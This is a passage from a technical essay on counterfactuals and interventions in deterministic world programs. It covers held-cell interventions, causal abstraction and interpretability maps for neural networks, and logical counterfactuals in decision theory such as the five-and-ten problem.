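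Icard's programs are Turing machines with variables on their tape. To intervene, we write the chosen values into some of the variables at the start and hold them there for the entire run. Before each instruction, the modified program checks whether the current cell belongs to a held variable. If so, the instruction runs as usual but doesn't change the cell. *On the Conditional Logic of Simulation Models* (Ibeling and Icard, 2018) uses the same definition for cells that contain 0 or 1, and describes it as running the program while ignoring every write to a held cell.

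Ibeling (2018) gives a small example in *Causal Modeling with Probabilistic Simulation Models*. A program writes 1 into its second cell if its first cell contains 1. In an ordinary run, both cells are 0. If we hold the first cell at 1, both cells contain 1 when the program halts. So if the first cell had been 1, the second would have been 1 too.

In Ibeling and Icard's main definition, "if A were true, B would be true" holds whenever every halting run of the modified program ends with B true. This condition is met automatically if no run halts, and a world program never halts. In an endless gate world, it would therefore be true both that c would be 0 if b were 0 and that c would be 1 if b were 0. We can avoid this by stopping the gate world after a chosen number of steps.

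The following table shows the first steps of the gate world under both kinds of intervention, with the values of a, b and c in that order.

| Change | Step 0 | Step 1 | Step 2 | Step 3 | Step 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 1,1,0 | 1,1,1 | 1,1,1 | 1,1,1 | 1,1,1 |
| Set b to 0 at step 2 | 1,1,0 | 1,1,1 | 1,0,1 | 1,0,0 | 1,0,0 |
| Hold b at 0 | 1,0,0 | 1,0,0 | 1,0,0 | 1,0,0 | 1,0,0 |
| Set c to 0 at step 2 | 1,1,0 | 1,1,1 | 1,1,0 | 1,1,1 | 1,1,1 |
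| Hold c at 0 | 1,1,0 | 1,1,0 | 1,1,0 | 1,1,0 | 1,1,0 |

The two interventions on b end in the same state, because the rule never turns b back to 1. They also agree in the wire world and the playback world, so both definitions fill in the missing rows with the same values. But holding b at 0 also changes the past, and produces the history that follows from the starting state (1,0,0).

If we override c once, the rule sets it back to 1 at the next step. If we hold c at 0, the rule still produces a 1 at every step, but the modified program discards it.

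No finite number of one-step overrides could keep c at 0 forever. Gladyshev and colleagues therefore also propose the structure intervention, which changes an entry in a variable's equation from a given step onwards. In the gate world, we could change the entry for a = 1 and b = 0 so that c becomes 1 instead of 0. This would turn the gate world into the wire world without changing any state in its history.

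### When the hold itself makes a difference

In the three toy worlds, only a cell's value matters, not whether an intervention is holding it there. But some programs can test whether a cell is being held. Ibeling and Icard describe a routine that copies a cell, flips the original from 0 to 1 or from 1 to 0, and then compares it with the copy. If the two are still equal, the flip failed, so an intervention is holding the cell. The routine then flips the cell again, which restores its original value in an ordinary run.

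Suppose we add this routine to the gate world, with some spare cells for the copies. At every step, it tests b by trying to flip it, then sets c to 0 if the flip failed and to a AND b otherwise. In an ordinary run, the routine doesn't change the values of a, b and c at the end of each step. But if we hold b at 1, the value it already has at the end of every step, the flip fails and c becomes 0. It is then true that c would have been 0 if b had been 1, although b and c are both in fact 1.

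This happens because b is 0 for a moment in the middle of each step, and holding it at 1 prevents that. If a cell had the same value throughout a run, holding it at that value would change nothing, because every blocked write would have written the value already there. In a deterministic model, a one-step override never has this side effect, because setting a variable at step n to the value it already has at step n leaves all the inputs to step n + 1 the same.

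Ibeling and Icard use the routine to construct programs with almost any pattern of counterfactuals. Such a program tests which cells we are holding and at which values, then runs a separate branch for each combination. One branch can set c to 0 when we hold b at 0, and another can set c to 1 when we hold both a and b at 0. As a result, very few principles about counterfactuals are true of all programs beyond these two: a held cell keeps its value, and the logical consequences of what would be true would also be true.

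Cautious monotonicity fails for interventions on a world program. It is the principle that if B and C would both be true if A were true, then C would be true if A and B were both true. Lewis's account and structural equation models both satisfy it. In an equation model, a counterfactual is about the solution to the equations after an intervention. If the solution for A = 1 already has B = 1 and C = 1, setting B to 1 as well doesn't change the solution.

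Icard's counterexample has two neighbours, Bea and Cam, who would both like to help Alf if he were in trouble. Neither wants to go if the other is already on the way. Each looks once to see whether the other is going, and then gets ready and leaves without checking again. In the program, A stands for Alf's being in trouble, B and C for Bea's and Cam's going to help, and D and E for their intentions to go. All five variables start at 0, and the program has four instructions:

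1. If A = 1 and C = 0, set D to 1.
2. If A = 1 and B = 0, set E to 1.
3. Set B to the value of D.
4. Set C to the value of E.

If we hold A at 1, both neighbours see that the other is not going, so D and E become 1, and then B and C become 1. If we hold both A and B at 1, Bea is already on her way when Cam looks, so the second instruction has no effect, E remains 0, and Cam stays at home. So Bea and Cam would both help if Alf were in trouble, but Cam would not help if Alf were in trouble and Bea were going to help.

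The example relies on an ambiguity about when Bea helps. When we hold only A, B becomes 1 near the end of the run, after Cam has looked. When we also hold B, it is 1 from the beginning. Ibeling and Icard acknowledge that the counterexample disappears if we give the variables time indices. They think requiring this in general would be too strict, partly because people often use programs whose inner workings they don't understand. For example, an image generator might add clouds and a blue sky when asked for a cityscape, but leave out the clouds when asked for a cityscape with a blue sky.

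That is a good reason to study programs without time indices, but it is a weaker reason when the hypotheses are complete worlds. A world program has a definite state at every step, so asking when Bea is on her way always has a definite meaning. Cautious monotonicity holds for one-step overrides in a deterministic program. If B would be true at step n after some intervention, then also setting B to true at step n does not change the resulting run.

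### Results that no procedure can compute

Defining an intervention exactly does not guarantee that its result can be computed. Ibeling and Icard prove that no procedure can decide, for every program and starting tape, whether the intervened program halts with a given result. The only exceptions are results that contradict the intervention or themselves, for which the answer is always no.

The proof uses the fact that holding a finite number of cells fixed leaves the rest of an infinite tape free, so the modified programs can still compute everything that Turing machines can. By Rice's theorem, no procedure can answer a question about what an arbitrary program computes unless the answer is the same for all programs. For example, no procedure can determine whether an arbitrary program halts with c equal to 0.

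By contrast, finding out whether any program at all has a given set of counterfactuals is easier. Ibeling and Icard show that this is about as hard as deciding whether a formula of propositional logic can be true, which may take a long time but is always possible. Their proof relies on the flip test, which lets them restrict the search to programs with a separate branch for each intervention.

We also can't always find out which variables affect which. Icard counts one variable as a direct cause of another if changing the first can change the second while all the others are held fixed. We can search through pairs of interventions until we find one that shows an effect, but if there is no effect, the search may never end. Icard considers a program that runs an arbitrary machine on the first variable and writes the result into the second. The first variable affects the second unless the machine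 computes a constant function, and no general procedure can determine whether it does.

The same difficulty arises without counterfactuals. If we hold no cells fixed, Ibeling and Icard's result is about whether the original program halts with a given output, which is equally undecidable. So undecidability doesn't imply that there is no fact about what would have happened, any more than it implies that there is no fact about what an ordinary program will do.

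The difficulty also depends on whether the question has a time limit. Gladyshev and colleagues point out that we can always decide whether given values at given steps cause a value at a fixed step, even in their models of Turing machines. Each variable depends on finitely many others with finitely many possible values, so we can run the model to the fixed step for every alternative. The problem becomes undecidable if we ask what would eventually happen, because deciding whether the machine would ever reach a final state is the halting problem.

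A single row of the table for c can always be computed, because it takes only one step of the rule. There may be no limit on the number of steps needed to find out whether a calculator would ever have shown 20. Even a run to a fixed step, which is always finite, could take far more time than a reasoner has.

### Programs with an order in time

*On Open-Universe Causal Reasoning* (Ibeling and Icard, 2019) restricts held-cell interventions to a class of programs without the strange behaviour above. Each variable's cell starts blank, and the program may write to it only once, so it cannot flip a cell and then flip it back.

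A program could still detect an intervention. A held cell has its value from the start, so the program could check whether a cell has a value before filling it. Ibeling and Icard therefore also require that holding variables at the values they would have had anyway never changes the result. They call such programs functional.

There must also be a computable way to assign a time to every variable so that causes always come before their effects. This excludes the loop in the example of Alf's neighbours, where Bea's going affects Cam's intention, which affects Cam's going, which affects Bea's intention and so her going. Finally, the program must still fill every variable under every computable intervention.

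Programs that meet these requirements are equivalent to structural equation models in which each variable depends only on earlier ones and a single procedure can compute all the equations. They are equivalent in the sense that every computable intervention leads to the same values in both.

Ibeling and Icard turn such a model into a program by writing a routine that calculates one variable at a time, first calculating any earlier variable it needs that is still blank. To turn a program into equations, they hold all but one variable at given values and run the program until it writes the remaining variable, which gives its value as a function of the others. Cautious monotonicity holds for all programs in this class. In *Probabilistic Reasoning across the Causal Hierarchy*, Ibeling and Icard (2020) later established a similar equivalence for programs that use random numbers.

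The original gate world does not belong to this class, because it writes to c at every step. We can fix this by giving each cell a separate copy for every step. The copies a₀, b₀ and c₀ contain the starting values 1, 1 and 0. For each later step, aₙ₊₁ equals aₙ, bₙ₊₁ equals bₙ, and cₙ₊₁ equals aₙ AND bₙ. The program now writes to each variable once, and the index n gives the order in time.

If we hold b₂ at 0 in this version, b₀ and b₁ are still 1, and b₃ onwards are 0. The copies of c are 0, 1, 1, 0, 0 and so on. We got the same run earlier by setting b to 0 at step 2. Because each step has its own copy of a cell, holding one copy fixed for the whole run is the same operation as overriding the original cell at one step.

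The flip test from the modified gate world stops working for the same reason. The value of b in the middle of a step and its value at the end are now different variables, so we can hold one without affecting the other. Similarly, whether Bea is on her way when Cam looks and whether she is on her way at the end are different variables. If we hold only the later one at 1, Cam still goes to help.

However, the conversion keeps the cells and equations of the original program. Another program with the same history could have different ones, which would give us different variables to intervene on.

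## Programs with the same history and different counterfactuals

Because a and b are 1 at every step, a compiler can turn the gate world into the playback world by constant folding, which means computing fixed values in advance. If the compiler treats only b as fixed, "a AND b" becomes "a AND 1", which simplifies to "a" and gives the wire world.

Neither change affects the output, but both affect what happens if we set b to 0, which changes c to 0 only in the gate world. The compiler is still correct, because it only has to preserve the output of the program as written, and that program never sets b to 0. But Ibeling and Icard define an intervention as a function that takes a program and returns a modified program. Its result depends on the program's instructions, which can differ between programs with the same output.

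We can even write a program that has the gate world's history and gives c any whole number we choose when b is set to 0. Suppose c can hold any whole number and its rule is "1 + k × (1 − b)" for some fixed k. Since b is always 1 in the history, c becomes 1 whatever k is. If we set b to 0, c becomes 1 + k, which we can make any whole number by choosing k.

The gate world and the playback world both predict the actual history with certainty, so no observation changes the odds between them. Any grounds for preferring one must come from the prior or from a restriction on the form of the hypotheses.

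### More variables, more interventions

Unlike constant folding, rewriting "a AND b" as "NOT (NOT a OR NOT b)" preserves the result in all four rows of the truth table. The new version computes p = NOT a and q = NOT b, then r = p OR q, and finally c = NOT r. If the program computes p, q and r within a single step and then discards them, its history is exactly that of the gate world, and overriding a or b affects c in the same way. But we can also set q to 1 while a and b both stay at 1, which makes c 0. The gate world has no variable between b and c that we could override.

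If p, q and r are cells that update once per step, the timing changes too. Let all three start at 0, the correct value for each when a and b are 1. The cells a, b and c then go through the same history as before. But if we set b to 0 at step 2, q changes at step 3, r at step 4 and c only at step 5. The counterfactual "if b had been 0 at step 2, c would have been 0 at step 3" is therefore false in this world, although it is true in the gate world.

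Geiger and colleagues give a similar example using their circuit of equality gates, in which two gates compare four inputs in pairs and a third compares the results. In a second circuit, one part compares the first pair, another computes the answer from all four inputs, and the output copies that answer. The two circuits give the same output for all sixteen combinations of inputs. Changing the result of the first comparison flips the output of the original circuit but not of the second, where no other part uses that result. We can reproduce the flip in the second circuit only by replacing the rule of the part that computes the answer. Whether the second circuit implements the first therefore depends on whether such a replacement counts as an intervention.

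### Keeping the rule apart from the starting state

Constant folding works on the gate world only because the compiler knows the starting state, so we could forbid any optimization that uses that state. The models of Gladyshev and colleagues already suit this rule because the equations make up the model and the starting values are given separately. The equation for c must then give a value for every combination of a and b. We may rewrite "a AND b" as "the smaller of a and b", but not as 1.

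This rules out an edit, but not the hypothesis that the edit produces. "c becomes 1" is a valid rule that someone could write down without optimizing anything, and with the starting state (1,1,0) it makes a complete world program. A reasoner who lists all pairs of rules and starting states will list both the gate world and the playback world, and will still need a way to choose between them.

The boundary between the rule and the starting state can also be unclear. Because a and b never change, a physicist in the gate world might regard them as constants of nature and include their values in the laws. The rule would then set c to "1 AND 1", which simplifies to 1 without using the starting state.

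We could also move information from the rule into the state. Suppose four extra cells store the table for c, and the rule looks up the entry for the current values of a and b. The gate world and the playback world now have the same rule, but the extra cells hold 0, 0, 0, 1 in the first and 1, 1, 1, 1 in the second. Their histories differ, so evidence could distinguish them. But this only helps in worlds that contain such a table.

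### One rule for the whole world

Physical laws usually apply the same way everywhere. Suppose a world contains a million gates, and a single rule makes each gate output the conjunction of its inputs. One gate only ever receives 1s, but the others receive every combination, so the history includes the rule's output for the inputs this gate never receives. A program that treats this gate as an exception must specify which gate it is, which takes about 20 bits because 2²⁰ is slightly more than a million. If each extra bit halves a program's prior weight, the exception makes the program about a million times less probable, before counting the bits that describe what the gate does instead.

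The Game of Life applies the same rule to every cell. A cell's next state depends on its own current state and those of its eight neighbours, and these nine cells can form 2⁹ = 512 patterns. A large and varied history will probably contain all of them. If so, only one rule of this form fits the history, and it gives a next state for every possible grid, including grids that cannot arise from any earlier grid.

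This depends on the world having enough variety. The toy worlds have only one gate, so "c becomes 1" isn't an exception to any broader rule. Even in a world with a million gates, if all their inputs were always 1, the rule "every gate outputs 1" would have no exceptions and would probably be shorter than the rule for conjunction.

The argument about the Game of Life also assumes that the rule depends on only nine cells. A rule that depends on a 25 × 25 block could match the Game of Life except that the middle cell is alive at the next step whenever the block forms a checkerboard. Under the ordinary rule that cell would be dead, because it has four live neighbours. If no such checkerboard occurs, the two rules produce the same history. The modified rule is also uniform, because the exception applies everywhere, and a checkerboard takes far fewer bits to describe than an arbitrary pattern of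 625 cells. Kosoy's changing constant of nature, which takes effect only when every pixel goes black, is the same kind of exception.

### Weighing the verdicts

Extra bits make a program less probable but don't exclude it, so a reasoner could keep all the programs that fit the history and average over the counterfactuals they imply. Suppose the gate world takes 100 bits to write down and the playback world takes 103. Their prior weights are 2⁻¹⁰⁰ and 2⁻¹⁰³, so the odds are 8 to 1 in favour of the gate world. The probability that c would have been 0 if b had been 0 is then 8/9.

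Adding the wire world at 103 bits makes the odds 8 to 1 to 1. The probability that c would have been 0 if b had been 0 falls to 8/10, because c stays at 1 in the wire world. The probability that c would have been 0 if a had been 0 is 9/10, because c would then be 0 in both the wire world and the gate world.

These numbers depend on the language we write the programs in. If the playback world took 100 bits and the gate world 103, the first calculation would give 1/9 instead of 8/9. For the toy worlds, it seems more natural for the playback program to be shorter, since "1" is shorter than "a AND b" in most languages. Solomonoff induction usually becomes less sensitive to the choice of language as evidence accumulates, because programs that make wrong predictions drop out. Here neither program ever makes a wrong prediction, so a three-bit difference matters as much after a billion steps as at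 the start.

It is also unclear what the probability of 8/9 is about. If there is a fact about which program the world runs, 8/9 expresses confidence that it is the gate world. But if a world program is true whenever it produces the right history, both programs are true and there is no uncertainty to express. If we instead defined counterfactual support as this weighted average, it would come in degrees that depend on the language.

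Averaging also assumes that we can identify the same variables in every program. A program might never store b and print a 1 in its place. We need a way to match variables across programs before we can ask what would have happened if b had been 0.

### Matching interventions through a map

Causal abstraction is a theory of when one causal model is a simplified version of another. Let L be a detailed, low-level model and H a simpler, high-level one. One map, τ, translates states of L into states of H. Another, ω, translates interventions on L into interventions on H. In the definition that Geiger and colleagues use, H is an abstraction of L if

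τ(Run(L after i)) = Run(H after ω(i)) for every intervention i that ω translates.

On the left, we intervene on the detailed model, run it and translate the result. On the right, we translate the intervention, apply it to the simpler model and run that model. This resembles the mirroring condition, with interventions in place of time steps.

*When Do Learned Blocks Preserve Causal Meaning?* (2026) points out that an exact match of this kind does not show where the low-level model represents each high-level variable. A constructive abstraction shows this by sorting the low-level variables into separate groups, one for each high-level variable and one for leftovers, and computing each high-level variable from its own group. Geiger and colleagues describe a small neural network in which one unit holds the amount by which the first input exceeds the second, or 0 if it doesn't, and another does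 the same with the inputs swapped. The high-level variable "the first two inputs are equal" is 1 when these two units hold the same value.

This lets us ignore some differences between texts. When p, q and r are temporary values, the gate world is a constructive abstraction of its rewritten version, where a, b and c correspond to themselves and p, q and r are leftovers. But under the same correspondence for a, b and c, the gate world is not an abstraction of the playback world, because overriding b in the playback world never affects c.

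Grouping the original variables can be too strict a requirement, because trained neural networks often spread information across many units. Geiger and colleagues mention a network in which researchers could not find the circuit of equality gates by grouping units, but found it after rotating the space of values in a hidden layer. Their account of implementation therefore allows a translation, which is an invertible recoding of the low-level variables, and requires the high-level model to be a constructive abstraction of the recoded system.

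If we allow every invertible recoding, the playback world computes a conjunction too. Let d equal c when a and b are both 1, and the opposite of c otherwise. We can recover c from a, b and d, so the recoding is invertible. After one step of the playback world, c is 1, so d is 1 if a and b are both 1 and 0 otherwise. The playback world is therefore the gate world when described in terms of a, b and d. The recoding leaves both states in the history unchanged and flips the third cell only in the six states that never occur. Similar recodings can turn any of the eight tables that fit the history into any other.

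This map satisfies the mirroring condition for all eight states, but the map itself performs the computation, since finding d requires checking whether a and b are both 1. Chalmers's requirement of separate regions excludes the map because d depends on all three cells. But this assumes that a, b and c are the real cells. If we start with a, b and d instead, c is the artificial variable that depends on all the others. Restricting the maps therefore requires a prior choice of variables, which the history does not determine.

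### Networks that implement every algorithm

Sutter, Minder and colleagues (2025), in *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma*, proved a general result of this kind for neural networks. They don't allow any recoding of a network's inputs or outputs, only of the layers in between, and they consider only interventions that set variables to values some input could produce. Even so, any network that solves a task implements any algorithm for that task, under five assumptions:

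- The possible inputs are countable, as strings of text are.
- Different inputs never produce the same values in a hidden layer, so no layer loses information.
- In every layer, each possible output has some setting of the hidden values that leads to it.
- The network has enough units, in the right order, to assign one to each variable of the algorithm and leave at least one spare in every layer.
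- The network gives the correct answer for every input.

The second assumption holds with probability 1 for transformers (the networks behind most language models) with random starting weights, provided the weights can be any real numbers. The third can fail in theory, but language models seem to satisfy it in practice.

The proof constructs the map one layer at a time. Because the hidden values identify the input, the map can compute the value the algorithm's variable would have, store it in one recoded coordinate, and keep the remaining information in the spare coordinates. After an intervention on the algorithm's variable, the map converts the new coordinates into hidden values that lead to the answer the algorithm would have given. Like d in the playback world, the map carries out the computation that the network is supposed to implement.

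Sutter and colleagues also tried to train such maps. In each trial, they ran a network on two inputs, recoded the hidden values, copied one or more coordinates from the second run into the first, and let the first run continue. The trial succeeded if the network's output matched the algorithm's output after the corresponding swap.

One task was to decide whether two pairs of objects match, meaning that both contain identical objects or both contain different ones. The success rate for algorithms that compare the pairs fell sharply in the network's third layer with rotations, but was nearly perfect in every layer with flexible non-linear maps. Even an untrained network with random weights scored over 80 percent with the most complex map. However, all the maps scored only about 50 percent for an algorithm that starts by copying the first object. Sutter and colleagues think their non-linear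 maps were not powerful enough for this.

The other task was to complete sentences such as "Friends Juana and Kristi found a mango at the bar. Kristi gave it to" with the right name. The language models had 31 million to 410 million parameters, and only the larger ones learned the task. The algorithm first works out the order of the names, then picks the one to output. Non-linear maps matched this algorithm perfectly to untrained models of every size. In the largest model, an eight-layer map scored almost perfectly throughout training, although the model only started to solve the task after about 3,000 training steps.

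These experiments go further than the theorem, which assumes that the network can solve the task. But when Sutter and colleagues tested a map on names absent from its training data, it had a low success rate. The theorem guarantees that a suitable map exists, but not that anyone can learn it from a limited number of examples or that a learned map will work in new cases.

Geiger and colleagues replied that the theorem is a stronger version of Putnam's argument, but they keep their account of implementation. They think the network implements all these algorithms in a minimal sense, because the map specifies exactly how to change the network to get each result that the algorithm predicts. But a good explanation may be missing. Suppose a child is shown a pair of shapes and a pair of faces, and can tell whether the pairs are alike, meaning that both have matching items or neither does. If she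 does this with a general algorithm for comparing pairs, she should also be able to do it with arrows that point up or down. A map that fits only the original examples gives us no reason to expect this.

This standard is less useful for a complete world program, because such a program never receives a new input. A reasoner who has seen only part of the history can check whether a map still works on later parts, but the recoding that turns the playback world into the gate world will always pass that test.

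A common compromise is to allow only linear recodings, such as rotations. Sutter and colleagues found that the success of linear maps followed the largest language model's actual ability more closely, but they could not formally justify preferring them. A later paper showed that linear maps can mislead too.

In *Parasite Features*, Sutter, Yao and colleagues (2026) imagine adding one unit to a language model. The unit is −1 if the subject of a sentence is masculine and +1 if it is feminine, and it has no outgoing connections, so the model behaves exactly as before. A linear map can combine this unit with the direction in the model's hidden values that controls whether the next verb is singular or plural. Swapping the combined coordinate between a sentence about a man and one about a woman then changes "is" to "are", as if the model made its verbs agree with gender. A crude version of this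 in the wire world is a single override that changes both a and b. When c responds, someone who treats it as an override of b will conclude that c depends on b.

Sutter and colleagues prove that an invertible linear map can make a model's output appear to depend on a feature of its input whenever one direction separates the inputs clearly enough and another controls the output, even if the model never uses the two together. They prove a similar result for rotations under stricter assumptions. In their experiments, a rotation followed by a linear map on two coordinates was enough to make verbs appear to depend on gender in a real language model.

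The same kind of map also appeared to locate a "carry the one" variable in two dimensions of a model that adds two-digit numbers. Changing these dimensions can make the model answer 81 instead of 91 for 27 + 64. But when Sutter and colleagues removed them, the model's accuracy fell only from 99.1 to 98.8 percent. This is strong evidence that the model doesn't rely on them for addition. It isn't proof, because language models can sometimes compensate for a missing part.

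## Supposing that a computation had a different output

A logical counterfactual supposes that a fixed computation on a fixed input had a different output. The gate world computes AND(1,1) at every step and stores the result in c, so we can ask what c would be if AND(1,1) were 0. Interventions, by contrast, change what a cell contains or how the world program sets it. They don't change logic, so 1 AND 1 is still 1 however we set a and b.

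We could find out what would happen if b were 0 by running the program with b set to 0. We can't do the same for the supposition that 1 AND 1 is 0, because no starting state makes it true, and a rule that gave 0 for these inputs would compute a different function. The supposition is impossible in the same way as 2 + 2 being 5. *Embedded Agency* (Demski and Garrabrant, 2019) calls such suppositions counterlogicals and points out that most existing accounts of counterfactuals don't cover them.

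### Why a deterministic agent would need them

Interest in logical counterfactuals within agent foundations comes from a problem about choice. *Toward Idealized Decision Theory* (Soares and Fallenstein, 2015) considers a deterministic decision procedure in a deterministic world. The procedure will select exactly one action, but to select the best one, it has to compare what would happen under each option. For every option it doesn't select, it has to suppose that a deterministic part of the world does something it doesn't do. *Functional Decision Theory in an Evolutionary Environment* (2020) states the problem in terms of the agent's decision algorithm f and its input x. The agent has to ask what would happen if f(x) had another value, although f(x) has only one possible value.

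We could get around this by overriding the agent's action, just as we override a cell. Soares and Fallenstein object that this favors defection even when two identical deterministic programs play one round of the prisoner's dilemma. Each gets 2 if both cooperate and 1 if both defect. If only one defects, it gets 3 and the other gets 0. An override changes one program's action but not the other's. If the other program cooperates with probability p, the first program's expected payoff is 2p if it cooperates and 2p + 1 if it defects, so defecting looks better whatever p is.

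But this comparison includes cases in which one program cooperates and the other defects, which can't happen when both run the same code on the same input. If their shared code returned "cooperate", each would get 2, and if it returned "defect", each would get 1. Many decision theorists still think that defecting is rational, because neither program's action affects the other's. Soares and Fallenstein disagree, and conclude that the agent should imagine a change in the output of its algorithm, not just of its own hardware.

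Yudkowsky and Soares (2017), in *Functional Decision Theory*, consider whether the agent could avoid this trouble by asking what would happen if it used a different decision function, which is at least possible. But suppose a predictor has already worked out what the agent's actual function will return. If the agent imagines using another function and wants the prediction to continue to match its action, it must still suppose that the actual function, which is fixed, had a different output.

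### The five-and-ten problem

Logical counterfactuals pose a problem even without a twin or predictor. In the five-and-ten problem, an agent can take a five-dollar bill or a ten-dollar bill and cares only about how much money it gets. Demski and Garrabrant model this with two programs, A for the agent and U for the universe. Each can refer to the code of both through quining, a standard technique for writing programs that contain their own description.

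```
U():
    if A() = 10, return 10
    if A() = 5, return 5

A():
    for a limited time, look for a proof of a sentence of the form
        "if A() = 5 then U() = x, and if A() = 10 then U() = y"
        where x and y are each 0, 5 or 10
    if there is a proof with x greater than y, return 5
    otherwise, return 10
```

The agent always takes the five dollars if it has enough time to search. This is surprising because five dollars is not better than ten, so we would expect the agent to find no proof that it is and to take the ten by default.

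The reason is a theorem that Martin Löb published in 1955 about formal systems that can reason about their own proofs. If such a system can prove "if P is provable, then P is true", it can also prove P. In symbols, with □X for "X is provable", this is □(□P → P) → □P.

Let P be the sentence "if A() = 5 then U() = 5, and if A() = 10 then U() = 0". The argument then goes as follows:

1. Suppose that P is provable and the agent finds a proof. Here x is 5 and y is 0, so the agent returns 5.
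2. The universe then returns 5 too, which makes the first half of P true.
3. The agent does not return 10. The second half of P is therefore also true, because in ordinary logic an "if" statement is true whenever its "if" clause is false.
4. So if P is provable, P is true. This reasoning uses only the code of the two programs, so the formal system can carry it out and prove "if P is provable, then P is true".
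5. By Löb's theorem, the system can prove P.
6. The agent finds the proof and takes the five dollars.

This form of the theorem puts no limit on proof length, but the agent's search has to stop at some point. *Parametric Bounded Löb's Theorem and Robust Cooperation of Bounded Agents* (Critch, 2016) gives a version for systems with limited memory and processing speed.

The agent's proof, which Demski and Garrabrant call spurious, contains no mistake. "If A() = 10 then U() = 0" is true because the agent takes the five instead of the ten, and it takes the five because it has proved this sentence. More thinking would not help the agent, since the sentence is true.

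Demski and Garrabrant admit that they cheated slightly by treating the two bills differently in the code, where the agent returns 5 if it finds a proof and 10 by default. They then consider an agent that looks for any proof about what both actions lead to, starting with the shortest, and takes the better action. This agent takes the 10, because it is very easy to prove that each action leads to the corresponding amount. But if we replace the universe with one that gives the same results through a complicated calculation, the genuine proof becomes longer while the spurious one hardly changes, so the shortest proof will be spurious.

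Making the agent unsure of its own action doesn't reliably help either. Suppose an agent almost always takes the left path and would go right only if a cosmic ray damaged its circuits. It can now work out what to expect if it goes right, but it will expect damaged circuits and the other harm they would cause. If it goes left for this reason, it is still choosing badly.

Another idea is to make the agent occasionally try each action at random, so that it learns the consequences. In Demski and Garrabrant's counterexample, an agent applies for a job as a security guard, and the interviewer can read its source code. A random theft might benefit the agent because the interviewer could not have predicted it, but a policy of stealing would not, because the interviewer would see it in the code. The agent learns what happens when its action departs from its algorithm, but it needs to know what would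 happen if the algorithm gave a different answer. Similarly, from a gate that sometimes misfires, we could learn what follows a misfire, but not what would follow if AND(1,1) were 0.

### When everything follows

The spurious proof relies on reading "if" as a material conditional. On this reading, "if AND(1,1) were 0, c would be 0" is true because AND(1,1) is not 0. For the same reason, the conditional is still true if "c would be 0" is replaced with "c would be 1" or "c would be 7".

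The same thing happens with counterfactuals about ordinary events. *A Tutorial Introduction to the Logic of Parametric Probability* (2012) discusses the philosopher Nelson Goodman's example of a piece of butter that someone ate yesterday without heating it. As material conditionals, "if it had been heated, it would have melted" and "if it had been heated, it would not have melted" are both true, and together they are equivalent to the statement that nobody heated the butter. The truth of a material conditional depends only on whether its component statements are true, so it gives no basis for choosing between the two.

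In proof-based counterfactuals, an action leads to an outcome only if the conditional connecting them is provable, rather than just true. Soares and Fallenstein describe a procedure that goes through the possible outcomes from best to worst and, for each one, through the agent's policies. It checks whether Peano arithmetic, a standard set of axioms for the whole numbers, proves "if the agent's program returns this policy, the environment returns this outcome". It recommends the first policy for which there is such a proof.

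One advantage of this method is that nobody has to specify where the agent is in the environment. Suppose a blackmailer has a copy of the agent's code and can predict the agent perfectly. He has a computer virus that will cost the agent $150 million unless the agent pays him $100 million, but he will release it only if he expects the agent to pay. The procedure first searches for a policy that provably costs nothing. If the code returns "refuse", the blackmailer's copy also returns "refuse" and he does nothing, so there is a proof that refusing costs nothing. The procedure doesn't have to locate the copy separately, because identifying it is part of the proof.

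The procedure can go wrong when we can also prove what the program returns. Soares and Fallenstein consider a program that always returns "Low" in an environment that pays 3 for "High", 2 for "Medium" and 1 for "Low". We can prove in arithmetic that the program doesn't return "Medium", so we can also prove that if it returned "Medium", the environment would pay 3. The procedure may therefore recommend "Medium" although "High" pays more. They wonder whether it makes sense to ask what would happen if this program chose "High", and whether a rock with "Low" written on it would be an agent.

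The procedure works better when the agent's program is the procedure itself. If it recommended a policy only because of a proof that the agent would not choose that policy, the agent would choose it and the proof would be wrong, which is impossible if arithmetic is consistent. So the agent can never have such a proof, and it picks the best policy for which an outcome is provable. However, this version must determine whether a proof exists among infinitely many candidates, which no computer can do in general.

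AND(1,1) is as predictable as the program that always returns "Low", since we can prove in one line that it is 1. If we suppose that it is 0, the proof-based method therefore gives c every value, just as the material conditional does. We could accept only the conclusion with the shortest proof, but two conflicting conclusions both have very short proofs. In one, the rule sets c to AND(1,1), so if AND(1,1) is 0, c is 0. In the other, AND(1,1) is 1, so c is 1, and therefore c is 1 if AND(1,1) is 0. Which proof is shorter depends on the details of the proof system. So the proof-based method takes a set of axioms as given and needs those axioms to leave the supposition open.

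### Probabilities for settled facts

A reasoner can be unsure of a mathematical fact before it has done the calculation, so perhaps it could use conditional probabilities instead of proofs. *Logical Induction* (2016) describes a logical inductor, a procedure that assigns probabilities to mathematical sentences and revises them day by day. The probabilities act as prices in a market where no trader with an efficient strategy can make unlimited profits while risking only a limited loss.

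The probability of a sentence φ given a sentence ψ is the probability of both divided by the probability of ψ. Suppose an inductor that has not yet learned how AND works assigns probability 0.10 to "AND(1,1) = 0" and 0.09 to "AND(1,1) = 0 and c = 0". The probability that c is 0 given that AND(1,1) = 0 is then 0.09/0.10, or 90 percent, which seems reasonable.

Once the inductor assigns probability 0 to AND(1,1) being 0, the probability of any outcome conditional on it becomes 0/0. *Logical Induction* sets such conditional probabilities to 1, because this makes the theorems easier to state and because anything follows from a contradiction. Conditional on AND(1,1) being 0, the inductor then assigns probability 1 to c being 0 and also to c being 1. The convention is optional, but without it these conditional probabilities are undefined.

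Stopping just before the probability reaches zero doesn't solve the problem. If the inductor later gives the two sentences probabilities of 0.0001 and 0.00002, the conditional probability has fallen from 90 percent to 20 percent. The theory guarantees good behaviour when we condition on a sentence consistent with the axioms, but not when we condition on one that contradicts them.

*Logical Induction* uses Fermat's last theorem to illustrate the kind of counterfactual reasoning we might hope for. In 1993, a mathematician would have said that if the theorem were false, certain unusual elliptic curves would exist. Since the theorem was proved in 1994, we can also derive 1 = 2 from its falsehood. The 1993 answer seems much better, and a logical inductor would probably have had sensible beliefs of this sort while the question was open. The paper describes finding reasonable answers to such counterfactual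 questions as an open problem.

It would still be unclear whether conditional probabilities are the right thing to ask for. Yudkowsky and Soares imagine someone choosing between a $1 bill and a $100 bill. If we learned that she took the $1, we might infer that she had a good reason, such as a nearby stranger paying $1,000 for $1 bills. But if she had taken the $1 instead of the $100, she would simply have been poorer. Similarly, someone who learned that AND(1,1) was 0 might conclude that "AND" was the name of some other function. Conditioning therefore takes as given the reasoner's earlier ignorance and associations.

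### A variable for the computation

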